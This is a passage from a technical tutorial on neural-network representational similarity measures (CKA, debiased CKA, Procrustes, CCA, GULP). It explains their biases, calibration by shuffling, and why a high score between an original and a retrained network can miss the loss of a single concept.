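The numerator is the sum of *d*² squared dot products. Each dot product is a sum of *n* random terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages *n*, and the numerator is about *nd*².

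On the bottom line, *XᵀX* has *d* diagonal entries, which are the neurons' dot products with themselves. Each is about *n*, so its square is about *n*². The other entries number roughly *d*², and their squares average *n*. This gives ‖*XᵀX*‖² ≈ *dn*² + *d*²*n* = *nd*(*n* + *d*). The same holds for *Y*, so the whole bottom line is also about *nd*(*n* + *d*), and

CKA ≈ *nd*² / *nd*(*n* + *d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

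With as many neurons as inputs, unrelated representations score 0.5. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) uses a slightly finer approximation, which gives *d* / (*n* + *d* + 1) for equal widths. Increasing the number of inputs to 10,000 photographs lowers the chance score of the 512-neuron layer to 0.05, but a convolutional layer with 98,304 neurons would still have a chance score of 0.91.

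The agreement comes from the diagonals of the kernel matrices. Vectors with many random coordinates have about the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. Both matrices therefore have large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small entries elsewhere.

The formula *d* / (*n* + *d*) usually overstates the chance score of a trained layer, because a few directions carry most of the layer's variance. If the directions have variances λ, the same calculation replaces *d* with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², a rough count of the directions with substantial variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that the effective dimension of trained layers is far smaller than their number of neurons. It is therefore safer to measure the chance score than to calculate it.

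Width also inflates the score when two representations are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that for two Gaussian representations with a fixed amount of shared signal and a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider. By the approximation above, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as about 0.63 when there are as many neurons as inputs.

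Procrustes similarity rises with width much as CKA does. Average CCA peaks where the number of neurons is close to the number of inputs, while SVCCA hardly changes because it keeps only a few directions. RSA with rank correlations stays near zero. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is *k* / (*n* − 1) at any width, which is about 0.01 with *k* = 10 neighbours and *n* = 1,024 inputs.

### Debiased CKA and centered kernel distance

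Since most of the chance score comes from the diagonals of the kernel matrices, the standard correction removes them. Let *K* and *L* be the two kernel matrices with zeros on the diagonal. The corrected estimate of HSIC, the quantity from which CKA is built, is

HSIC = [*S* + *kl* / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2*r* / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

Here *S* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and *k* and *l* are the sums of all entries in *K* and *L*. Multiplying each input's row total in *K* by its row total in *L* and adding up the results gives *r*. The terms with *k*, *l* and *r* account for the centering. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula and can be slightly negative.

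Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had 10 to 250,000 columns. By their formula, ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width.

They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, even after they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that later layers match the brain better. For magnetic recordings (MEG), the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and for the unshuffled MEG data, and slightly positive for unshuffled brain scans (fMRI).

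Despite its name, debiased CKA is not free of bias. In November 2026, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning no formula whose average over repeated samples always equals the true value. Suppose all neurons in one system respond to inputs in the same way. In the other system, a share *p* of the neurons respond in that way too, and the rest respond in an unrelated way. The true CKA is then

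*p* / √(2*p*² − 2*p* + 1)

A researcher who records *N* randomly chosen neurons from the second system learns about *p* only from how many of them are of the first type. That count follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate based on it is a polynomial in *p*. The true CKA is not a polynomial in *p*, so no estimate can match it on average over any range of *p*. Squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√*p* in this example, has no unbiased estimator for the same reason.

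The proof assumes that researchers sample neurons, as they do in a brain. With artificial networks, they can record the whole layer and sample only the inputs. The three HSIC terms then have unbiased estimates, but the debiased score is a ratio of these estimates and is generally still biased, so it is a large improvement but not an exact correction.

Centered kernel distance (CKD) avoids the problem by subtracting where CKA divides:

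CKD² = HSIC(*X*, *X*) + HSIC(*Y*, *Y*) − 2 HSIC(*X*, *Y*)

CKD² has an unbiased estimator because sums and differences of unbiased estimates are unbiased, but the square root of that estimator is not unbiased for CKD itself. Xiong and colleagues also bounded the estimator's variance. With *M* inputs and *N* neurons from each system, the bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/*M* + 1/*N*, however complex the inputs are. Recording many more inputs than neurons, or the reverse, therefore does little to lower the bound. CKD also obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful for comparing versions of a model retrained every month.

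But CKD, like Procrustes distance, depends on the overall scale of the activations. In the worked example with the four photographs, CKD² is 1.5 if HSIC averages over all pairs of inputs, and doubling all activations in both networks would multiply it by 16. Xiong and colleagues chose CKD because its errors are easier to analyse, and they do not recommend it over other measures in general.

Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on whether the measured neurons are the whole population or a sample. Two independent Gaussian matrices with as many neurons as inputs score 0.5. If these neurons are the whole population, the true CKA is 0 and the score is too high. If they are random samples from two much larger populations, the full populations may represent the inputs identically, in which case the true CKA is 1 and the score is too low. Correcting for the sampling of neurons can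 reverse a conclusion. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) analyzed recordings from the visual area V1. When they corrected only for the number of inputs, CKA between object categories was low, which suggested that V1 separates the categories. When they also corrected for the number of neurons, CKA was close to 1.

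### Searching many layer pairs

When two networks differ in depth, it is unclear which layers to compare. Researchers often try every pair of layers and report the highest score. Even if no pair is related, some will score higher than others by chance, and the reported score will be the highest of these.

Deeper networks offer more pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that if chance scores vary around μ with a typical spread of σ, the expected maximum over *m* pairs is at most

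μ + *C*σ√(log *m*)

for some constant *C*. The inflation grows slowly. Going from two layers per network to 128 raises the number of pairs from 4 to 16,384, but the square root of the logarithm grows only 2.6 times. The layer search also adds to the effect of width, because μ is already above zero for wide layers. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if they have nothing in common.

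Comparing a network with its retrained copy avoids most of this distortion because the engineers can choose the layer in advance, though a wider layer still raises the score.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer search with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure. It compares two networks' score with the scores the same networks get when their inputs no longer match.

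1. Compute the score *s* in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the old network's activations for one photograph sit next to the new network's activations for another, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put all the scores in ascending order, including *s*, and take as the threshold τ the one about 95 percent of the way up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
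4. Report (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the networks and leaves each layer's width, variances and distances between points unchanged, so any remaining score is due to chance. If the robot's networks score 0.70 and the threshold is 0.57, the calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.30. Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1.

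When a reported score is the best from a search over layers, the shuffled scores it is compared with must come from the same search. Each round applies one shuffle to all layers of the second network, computes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the maximum. The threshold comes from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best one still inflates the result.

For linear CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, so computing time is no reason to skip them. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so they need restricted shuffles that keep related frames together. Xiong and colleagues object that an empirical zero point does not correct for bias from sampling inputs or neurons. A score above the zero point also shows only that the two representations are related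 in some way.

### The convergence debate

The calibration matters for the claim in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if some train on images and others on text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the paper's comparison on 1,024 image-text pairs, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Some layers had eight times as many neurons as inputs, and each pairing's score was the highest across all pairs of layers.

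They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairings) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

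Calibration removed most of the trend for measures that compare the whole geometry, leaving 0.45. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so the trend it showed before calibration probably came largely from the layer search. The trend barely changed for nearest neighbours. Better language models increasingly agree with vision models about which inputs are close together, but not about how close they are. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which compares short distances, showed no alignment after calibration.

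Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original. Sharing neighbours takes less agreement than sharing a geometry, so the evidence supports the weaker part of the Platonic claim. All 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model scored above chance even on CKA, so the two kinds of model are still related. The main effect of calibration was to remove the rise in global similarity with model ability. These results do not cover two training runs of one design, which can be much more alike than a vision model and a language model.

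### Inputs that span many categories

Shuffling cannot correct for a poor choice of inputs. Researchers usually measure similarity on one dataset at a time, and the result may not hold on another, as Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*.

One reason is that categories can dominate the score. Split each input's activations into the average for its category and its deviation from that average, so that *X* = *M* + *W*. The kernel matrix then becomes

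*XXᵀ* = *MMᵀ* + *MWᵀ* + *WMᵀ* + *WWᵀ*

If the inputs include dogs, cars and furniture, the category averages lie far apart and *MMᵀ* dominates. Any two competent classifiers separate these categories, so this term is similar for both. If all the inputs are dogs, every row of *M* is the same, so centering removes *M* and only *WWᵀ* is left.

Suppose two networks' average representations of ten categories match perfectly, but their variation within each category is unrelated. The category averages vary along nine directions, with variance 1 in each, and individual inputs deviate from those averages along 90 directions, with variance 0.1 in each. Half of each network's variance is therefore unrelated to the other's. CKA squares the variances, so it is 9 / (9 + 0.9), or 0.91, across all ten categories, but it would be 0 on inputs from a single category.

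*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA on such mixed inputs measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. The evidence comes from a 2026 challenge at Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment, that used 141 vision models. In one track, contestants looked for the 1,000 images on which the models' representations differed most. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only photographs of dogs and their wild relatives and lowered the average CKA to 0.45. The 72nd-place entry lowered it to 0.61. The winners also ran a long search through 6,250 such photographs for the ones on which the models differed most, so the restriction to dogs doesn't explain the whole difference.

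The goal of the other track was to find the 20 most similar models. One entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached an average CKA of 0.73 by selecting closely related convolutional networks and some lightweight hybrids. "Dogs aren't Cars" reports that the most similar models were those with the lowest capacity. It attributes this to small models lacking the capacity for idiosyncrasies and falling back on what the task requires. But the most similar models also tended to share a convolutional design, so it is hard to separate the effect of capacity from that of architecture.

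Inputs can also mislead when two properties always occur together. If only two of the four photographs in the worked example are kept, the person by day and the empty scene at night, a network that encodes only lighting and a network that encodes only people have identical kernel matrices. Their CKA is then 1, compared with 0 on all four photographs. Dujmovic et al. (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, show that confounded image sets can give high RSA scores to systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. They think the datasets in current use probably contain such confounds.

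This is a practical danger for the robot. If the engineers' photographs show people only in daylight, and the retrained network encodes daylight where the old one encoded people, no similarity measure could detect the change from those photographs.

### Harmless changes that lower the score

A low score can be misleading too. Davari and colleagues took a set of activations, moved some of the points a long way in one direction, and compared the result with the original. As the distance grows, the direction of the move accounts for nearly all the variance of the altered copy, and CKA compares little else. If a share ρ of the points stays put, with ρ at most one half, linear CKA approaches

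ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (mean of ‖*x*‖² over all points) · √(participation ratio)

Yet the next layer doesn't notice the move if its weights are at right angles to that direction. The same goes for a readout.

In one experiment, researchers took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted the activations of one whole class of images away from the others, in the last layer before the output, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original activations fell to almost 0, although a single linear classifier still labeled more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both versions. Shifting the activations of one image out of 10,000 could also sharply lower CKA, but only if the shift was very large.

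Next, they trained the network further to keep its outputs while producing a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. The patterns included a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting scores came close to these pictures, and accuracy fell from 85.9 percent to between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. The same method could make all the layers look alike or all look different. In one network they inspected, training had moved part of a single class away from everything else, the change they had analysed.

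These changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. But they cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused striking patterns of CKA scores in large networks. Similar effects can arise without outliers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating some neurons in one network can make its linear CKA with another tend to zero, even though both compute the same function. In the worked example, if the old network has 100 copies of the person neuron and the new one has 100 copies of the lighting neuron, with the outgoing weights divided by 100 to compensate, CKA is 0.02, although the next layer receives the same signals from both.

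High scores between dissimilar networks are just as easy to find. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different, and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues changed how the neurons of a digit-recognition network were organized. CKA, RSA and a Procrustes score stayed statistically the same, but other tests clearly distinguished the altered networks.

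### What to report with a score

A trustworthy report of a similarity score, such as a CKA of 0.9, names the exact version of the measure, including the kernel and whether the estimate is debiased. It also gives the number of inputs, the width of both layers, how the researchers chose the layers, and how many pairs they tried. It includes the threshold from shuffled inputs next to the score. If the researchers searched over layers, they should run the same search on the shuffled inputs to get that threshold.

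The report also has to describe the inputs. For the robot, this includes how many photographs show people, in what light and positions, and which situations are missing. A separate score for photographs with people would show whether the networks agree on anything finer than the difference between a person and an empty aisle. The engineers should also recompute the score on random subsets of the photographs and without the most extreme ones. If leaving out a handful of images lowers CKA from 0.9 to 0.5, the original score mostly reflected those images.

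## What a similarity score implies for a single concept

Suppose a robot's engineers compare its old network with the retrained one. They collect plenty of varied photographs, choose the layer in advance and check the score against shuffled inputs. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.998. The new network may still have stopped encoding people altogether, because CKA averages over a great many possible concepts, and "person" can have almost no weight in that average.

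### Agreement between readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA, which appear to compare geometry, also measure how closely readouts fitted to the two networks agree.

The argument starts from a target, a list *z* with one number per input, such as 1 for every photograph with a person and −1 for every photograph without one. Each network's scores for these photographs are the weighted sum of its activations that best matches the target, subject to a penalty that keeps either the weights or the output small. The agreement between two networks on this target is the dot product of their lists of scores.

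The penalty determines which similarity measure comes out. If it applies only to the weights, each neuron's best weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. Up to a constant factor, the scores are then *XXᵀz*, the kernel matrix times the target. With *K* for the old network's kernel matrix and *L* for the new one's,

agreement on *z* = ⟨*Kz*, *Lz*⟩ = *zᵀKLz*

Averaging this quantity over random targets whose labels have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across inputs gives the sum of the products of matching entries in *K* and *L*. This sum is the numerator of CKA, and dividing it by the product of the two matrices' Frobenius norms gives CKA. If the penalty applies to the output instead, the best weights are those of ordinary linear regression, and the same steps give the average squared canonical correlation.

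The four photographs from the worked example show what goes into the average. The target for lighting is 1, 1, −1, −1. Multiplying it by the old kernel matrix scales it by 4, and multiplying it by the new one scales it by 16. For the person target, 1, −1, 1, −1, the factor is 4 in both networks. With both targets scaled to length 1, the agreement is 4 · 16 = 64 for lighting and 4 · 4 = 16 for person. Four photographs have two more independent labellings, but neither network can reproduce them, so they add nothing. The total is 80, the same number we got by multiplying the two tables cell by cell, and lighting contributes four fifths of it.

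### Average case and worst case

The random targets in this average don't resemble concepts, because each photograph gets its label regardless of what it shows. Two nearly identical pictures of a forklift are as likely to get opposite labels as matching ones. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams also sketch a version in which similar inputs tend to get similar labels. This brings the targets closer to real concepts, but the result is still an average over many targets rather than a result for a single concept.

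They derive the extremes as well. Over all targets of length 1, the best and the worst agreement are the largest and the smallest eigenvalue of

(*KL* + *LK*) / 2

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. The numerator of CKA is the sum of all the eigenvalues of this matrix, so it can be large even when the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The smallest eigenvalue can also be negative, in which case the two networks' readouts of the same target partly contradict each other.

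The worst case over all possible targets is not much use either. Suppose every photograph has the same label. Centered activations average zero across the photographs, so no weighted sum of them can predict that label, and the agreement is zero even between a network and itself. The worst case is informative only if it is limited to targets that a weighted sum of the old network's activations can predict.

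### What a small Procrustes distance adds

Procrustes distance is stricter than the average over readouts. Scale both representations to size 1, and let *P* be the Procrustes distance between them and *D*² the average squared distance between their readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that

*P*⁴ / *R* ≤ *D*² ≤ (4*P*² − *P*⁴) / *R*

*R* is the participation ratio of *K* − *L*, roughly the number of directions in which the two kernel matrices differ. It is at least 2 with this scaling. The right-hand inequality implies that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average readout distance. The left-hand inequality gives the converse only when *R* is small, meaning that the networks differ mainly in a few directions.

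A difference that spreads over many directions can be large and still barely affect the average. Suppose half of a layer's variance lies along one direction, and the other half is spread evenly over a hundred more. Suppose also that retraining keeps the large direction and replaces the hundred small ones with unrelated signals. *R* is 200, *D*² is 0.005, and *P* is 1. CKA is 0.99 and the Procrustes cosine is 0.5. A hundred concepts could disappear this way, and someone who looked only at CKA would probably call the networks nearly identical.

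*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same asymmetry in an experiment. The researchers started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to reach chosen combinations of similarity scores with recordings from a monkey's brain. A high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA could come with a low Procrustes score.

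### The guarantee that remains

The identity behind these results does yield a guarantee for a single concept, and the rest is arithmetic. With the labels random as before, the average squared distance between the two networks' readouts equals ‖*K* − *L*‖², the squared distance between the kernel matrices. (Centered kernel distance, which Xiong and colleagues analysed, is this same quantity up to scale.) If both kernel matrices have size 1, the sum of the products of their matching entries is CKA, so

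‖*K* − *L*‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 CKA = 2(1 − CKA)

Multiplying a list of length 1 by a matrix can't produce a list longer than the size of the matrix. For every target *z* of length 1, therefore,

‖*Kz* − *Lz*‖ ≤ √(2(1 − CKA))

At a CKA of 0.99, the two readouts of any concept differ by at most 0.141. For a random target, the difference is typically smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, so with 10,000 photographs it is about 0.0014. The bound is a hundred times larger because it must also hold for the least favourable concept.

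Whether 0.141 is a small difference depends on how strong the concept's readout was to begin with. For a concept that lies along one principal component with variance λₖ, the old readout has length

λₖ / √(Σ λᵢ²)

If this exceeds 0.141, some of the concept must survive in the new network. If it is smaller, the concept may be gone entirely. The limit is nearly tight. If a layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances 0.99 and 0.141, and retraining deletes the smaller one, CKA is 0.99 even though the lost direction carried an eighth of the layer's variance.

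| CKA | Largest possible difference between readouts | Largest share of variance that a lost component can have had |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.447 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 12% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 4% |

Only a CKA of exactly 1 guarantees that two networks share every concept, however weak. Even then, the guarantee covers only the inputs in the comparison, unless those inputs are enough to determine the whole task, as *Contravariance Theory* points out.

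The guarantee also concerns readouts fitted separately to each network, not old weights applied to new activations.

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) had already set out to build a distance around such a guarantee in *GULP*. Earlier comparisons based on probes required someone to choose the tasks. GULP is defined as the largest gap between the two networks' predictions over all targets of limited size, where the predictions come from ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The formula they compute can be larger than this, because their proof equates the largest average gap with the average of the largest gaps, which can be bigger. The formula is therefore an upper limit on the worst case, and a loose one when the networks differ in many directions. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams derive the same formula as an average over random targets, so it both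 limits the worst case and gives an average, as ‖*K* − *L*‖ does for CKA.

### Losing "person" at a CKA of 0.998

Suppose the robot's layer has four uncorrelated directions, which encode lighting, shelf contents, floor colour and the presence of a person. Their variances are 10, 5, 2 and 0.5. Retraining preserves the first three perfectly and replaces the person signal with one of equal variance that is unrelated to anything in the old layer.

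CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance here, because the variance is the same in both networks:

CKA = (10² + 5² + 2²) / (10² + 5² + 2² + 0.5²) = 129 / 129.25 = 0.998

The Procrustes cosine uses the variances themselves, so it is 17/17.5, or 0.971. Three of the four canonical correlations are 1 and the last is 0, so the mean squared CCA is 0.75. The presence of a person no longer correlates with any weighted sum of the new activations, so even a probe retrained on them would do no better than guessing.

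The guarantee holds, but at this CKA it allows readouts to differ by up to 0.062, which is more than the entire length of the old readout for "person" (0.044). CKA would have to be above 0.999 to rule out a complete loss of that readout.

The same calculation for the other three directions shows how much depends on variance:

| Signal replaced | Variance | CKA | Procrustes cosine | Mean squared CCA |
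|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 10 | 0.226 | 0.429 | 0.75 |
| Shelf contents | 5 | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.75 |
| Floor colour | 2 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.75 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.75 |

Cloos and colleagues showed that, in general, when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component, the Procrustes cosine falls by that component's share of the variance, and CKA by its share of the squared variances. They replaced components in five sets of monkey brain recordings, and the measured scores followed this rule closely. Converting the cosine to an angle makes small losses easier to see. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle, losing "person" lowers the Procrustes score to 0.85 and CKA to 0.96.

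CCA appears to detect the loss best in this table only because the layer has four directions. In a layer with 512, completely losing one concept would lower mean squared CCA from 1 to 0.998. Ordinary retraining also changes many noisy directions, so such a small drop would be easy to miss. SVCCA's result depends on how much variance it keeps. The usual 99 percent threshold keeps all four directions and gives 0.75, but a 97 percent threshold would drop "person" from both networks and give a perfect score.

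Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because no single value works for every measure and dataset. Cloos and colleagues adjusted random data to make it increasingly similar to each set of recordings, and noted the similarity score at which a decoder could extract 90 percent of the information about the monkey's task that the real recordings contained. For one set, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for another. In one case, CKA was close to its maximum while the adjusted data still encoded the task less well than the recordings did.

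### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real network in 2021. They took the last layer of a BERT language model, which has 768 neurons, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. As they went, they measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original, and fitted new probes to test how well they could still distinguish positive from negative sentences using the reduced layer. The probe's accuracy was 80 percent before any deletions, and guessing would give 50 percent.

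A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the original and altered layer exceeded the average distance between BERT models that differed only in their random initialization.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

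By the time CKA crossed the threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Projection-weighted CCA did best here, but it also changes a lot when only the random start changes. In a second test, Ding and colleagues combined ten random starts with 14 levels of deletion and checked how well each distance tracked the loss of probe accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.870 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.860 for Procrustes and 0.751 for CKA. When they varied the depth of the layer instead of deleting components, the order reversed: 0.829 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.905 for CKA. Procrustes was close to the best in both cases.

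The deletion test makes the loss of a concept easier to detect than it would be after real retraining, because it compares a layer with a copy that differs only in the deletion. Real retraining would also introduce the ordinary differences between two runs. The robot's Procrustes cosine of 0.971 would raise suspicion only if harmless retraining usually scored higher.

Larger language models seem to show the same dependence on a few components. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neighbouring layers within each of two LLaMA-2 chat models. CKA between layers closely followed how well their top three principal components matched, but not how well their top ten did. These comparisons were within one network rather than between two training runs, but the formula for CKA is the same. When a single component has nearly all the variance,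 CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two networks' first components, as *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) notes. Everything else in the layer could then change with almost no effect on CKA.

### Do important concepts carry high variance?

One could object that a network is unlikely to put an important concept in a direction with 3 percent of the variance, and that it is reasonable for CKA to give small directions little weight because they contain mostly noise. The objection has some merit. The large components recur across training runs and mostly determine the distances between activations, which Kornblith and colleagues point out are useful in practice. Style transfer, for instance, uses these distances to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. If "person" were one of a few classes that the network had learned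 to tell apart, it would probably have a large variance in the last layers.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the assumption directly by training small networks to report two properties of a 32-bit string. The easy property was the value of one particular bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Each property had its own output, so the two mattered equally to the task, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

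In the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. The inputs formed two clusters when plotted on the first two principal components, but these depended entirely on the easy property, and the hard one was practically invisible. The network still used the hard property's direction. When the researchers shifted the activations along it, the network's answer about the hard property flipped and its answer about the easy one did not. The shift needed was smaller than for the easy property, as expected for a direction with less variance.

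This is partly because networks learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Properties present in 10 percent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, even though accuracy was again perfect on both.

The bias sometimes favours harder properties. Lampinen and colleagues found that in ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, even though shape was harder to learn. The small networks also slightly favoured the hard property when trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The variance a concept accounts for therefore depends on details of training that have little to do with how the concept is used, so a small variance is poor evidence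 that the concept is unimportant.

For the robot, rarity matters in the comparison photographs as well as in training. If a person's presence moves the activations a distance *d* along some direction, and a share *q* of the photographs show a person, this produces a variance of

*q*(1 − *q*)*d*²

If people appear in 2 percent of the photographs, the variance is about 0.02*d*². If they appear in half, it is 0.25*d*², roughly 13 times as much. Suppose the variance of 0.5 in the robot example came from a set with people in 2 percent of the photographs. On a balanced set it would be about 6.4, and if the other variances stayed the same, CKA between the same two networks would be 0.87 instead of 0.998. The engineers can therefore make CKA much more sensitive to a concept by choosing a set of photographs in which it varies a lot, but they have to know which concept they care about.

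### Comparing the concept directly

Once the engineers know the concept, they don't need the average, because the agreement *zᵀKLz* is defined for any single target. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams suggest that fixing the target may suit comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis. The engineers would label each photograph by whether it shows a person, then fit one readout to the old layer and one to the new. On held-out photographs, they would measure each readout's accuracy and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

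Comparing two readouts requires checking both how accurate each one is and how often they agree. Two readouts that are each correct on 90 percent of the photographs can still disagree on as many as 20 percent, if they make their mistakes on different photographs. Two readouts that agree closely can also both be inaccurate.

The fitting method can greatly change how similar two readouts appear. The readout behind CKA weights each neuron by its covariance with the target, which favours high-variance directions. Suppose the person labels have a correlation of 0.1 with lighting, perhaps because the warehouse has more staff by day. In the four-direction example, the old layer's "person" readout then consists mainly of lighting, which contributes 1 (its variance of 10 times 0.1), while the person direction contributes 0.5. The new layer has lost "person" but still has lighting, so the two readouts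 have a cosine of 0.90. With ordinary linear regression, which removes the effect of variance, the cosine is 0.1 and the loss is obvious.

In a wide layer with few photographs, ordinary regression can fit almost any labels. Ridge regression is a compromise that multiplies the part of the target along a component with variance λ by λ / (λ + γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. Components with variance well above γ are almost unchanged, and those with variance well below it shrink to nearly zero. γ should be no larger than about 0.5 for the regression to detect the person direction. GULP uses the same factor to compare representations over all targets, so it behaves like CCA when γ is zero and more like CKA when γ is large. With γ = 0.5, a normalized similarity built from these factors would be 0.90 after the loss of "person", compared with 0.75 for CCA and 0.998 for CKA.

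Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked how well such distances predict differences between readouts. They gave random labels to 5,000 images, fitted ridge regressions to 37 image networks, and measured how much each pair's predictions differed on other images. At each penalty strength, the GULP distance with the same penalty tracked those differences best. But random labels favour a measure that averages over random targets. In preliminary experiments, GULP failed to predict the differences when the team replaced linear regression with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting classifiers. Many detectors are fitted this way, so it is safer to test the type of readout that the robot will use.

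A direct comparison covers only the concepts someone chose to test. Ding and colleagues raise this objection to measuring similarity with a handful of probes, which may miss other differences. This is a good reason to keep computing general measures as well, and Xiong and colleagues recommend using several together. A low score can prompt the engineers to look for a change they had not expected. If the score is high, they still have to test "person" separately.

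## Whether similarity on test data predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the robot's engineers have tested "person" directly, and the old and new readouts agree on all 10,000 of their photographs, in which everyone happens to wear a high-visibility vest. If a neuron in the old network responds to human shapes and one in the new network responds to vests, their activations can be identical across these photographs, and every similarity measure can give a perfect score. The two neurons would respond differently to a person wearing a dark coat instead of a vest.

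No similarity measure can detect that two networks differ on people in dark coats if the comparison photographs include no one in a dark coat, because neither network's matrix has a row for such a person. A score on 10,000 randomly chosen warehouse photographs is good evidence about the next 10,000 photographs of the same kind. Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind that neither the training data nor the comparison data contained. A high score is evidence about them only if the networks that training produces tend to differ on both kinds of input or on neither, and whether they do is an empirical question.

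### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT language model 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new pairs from MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average.

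The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This assumption fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. When the subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, and guessing would give 50. Across all the pairs on which this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories of HANS, so they differed mostly in how far they relied on this shortcut.

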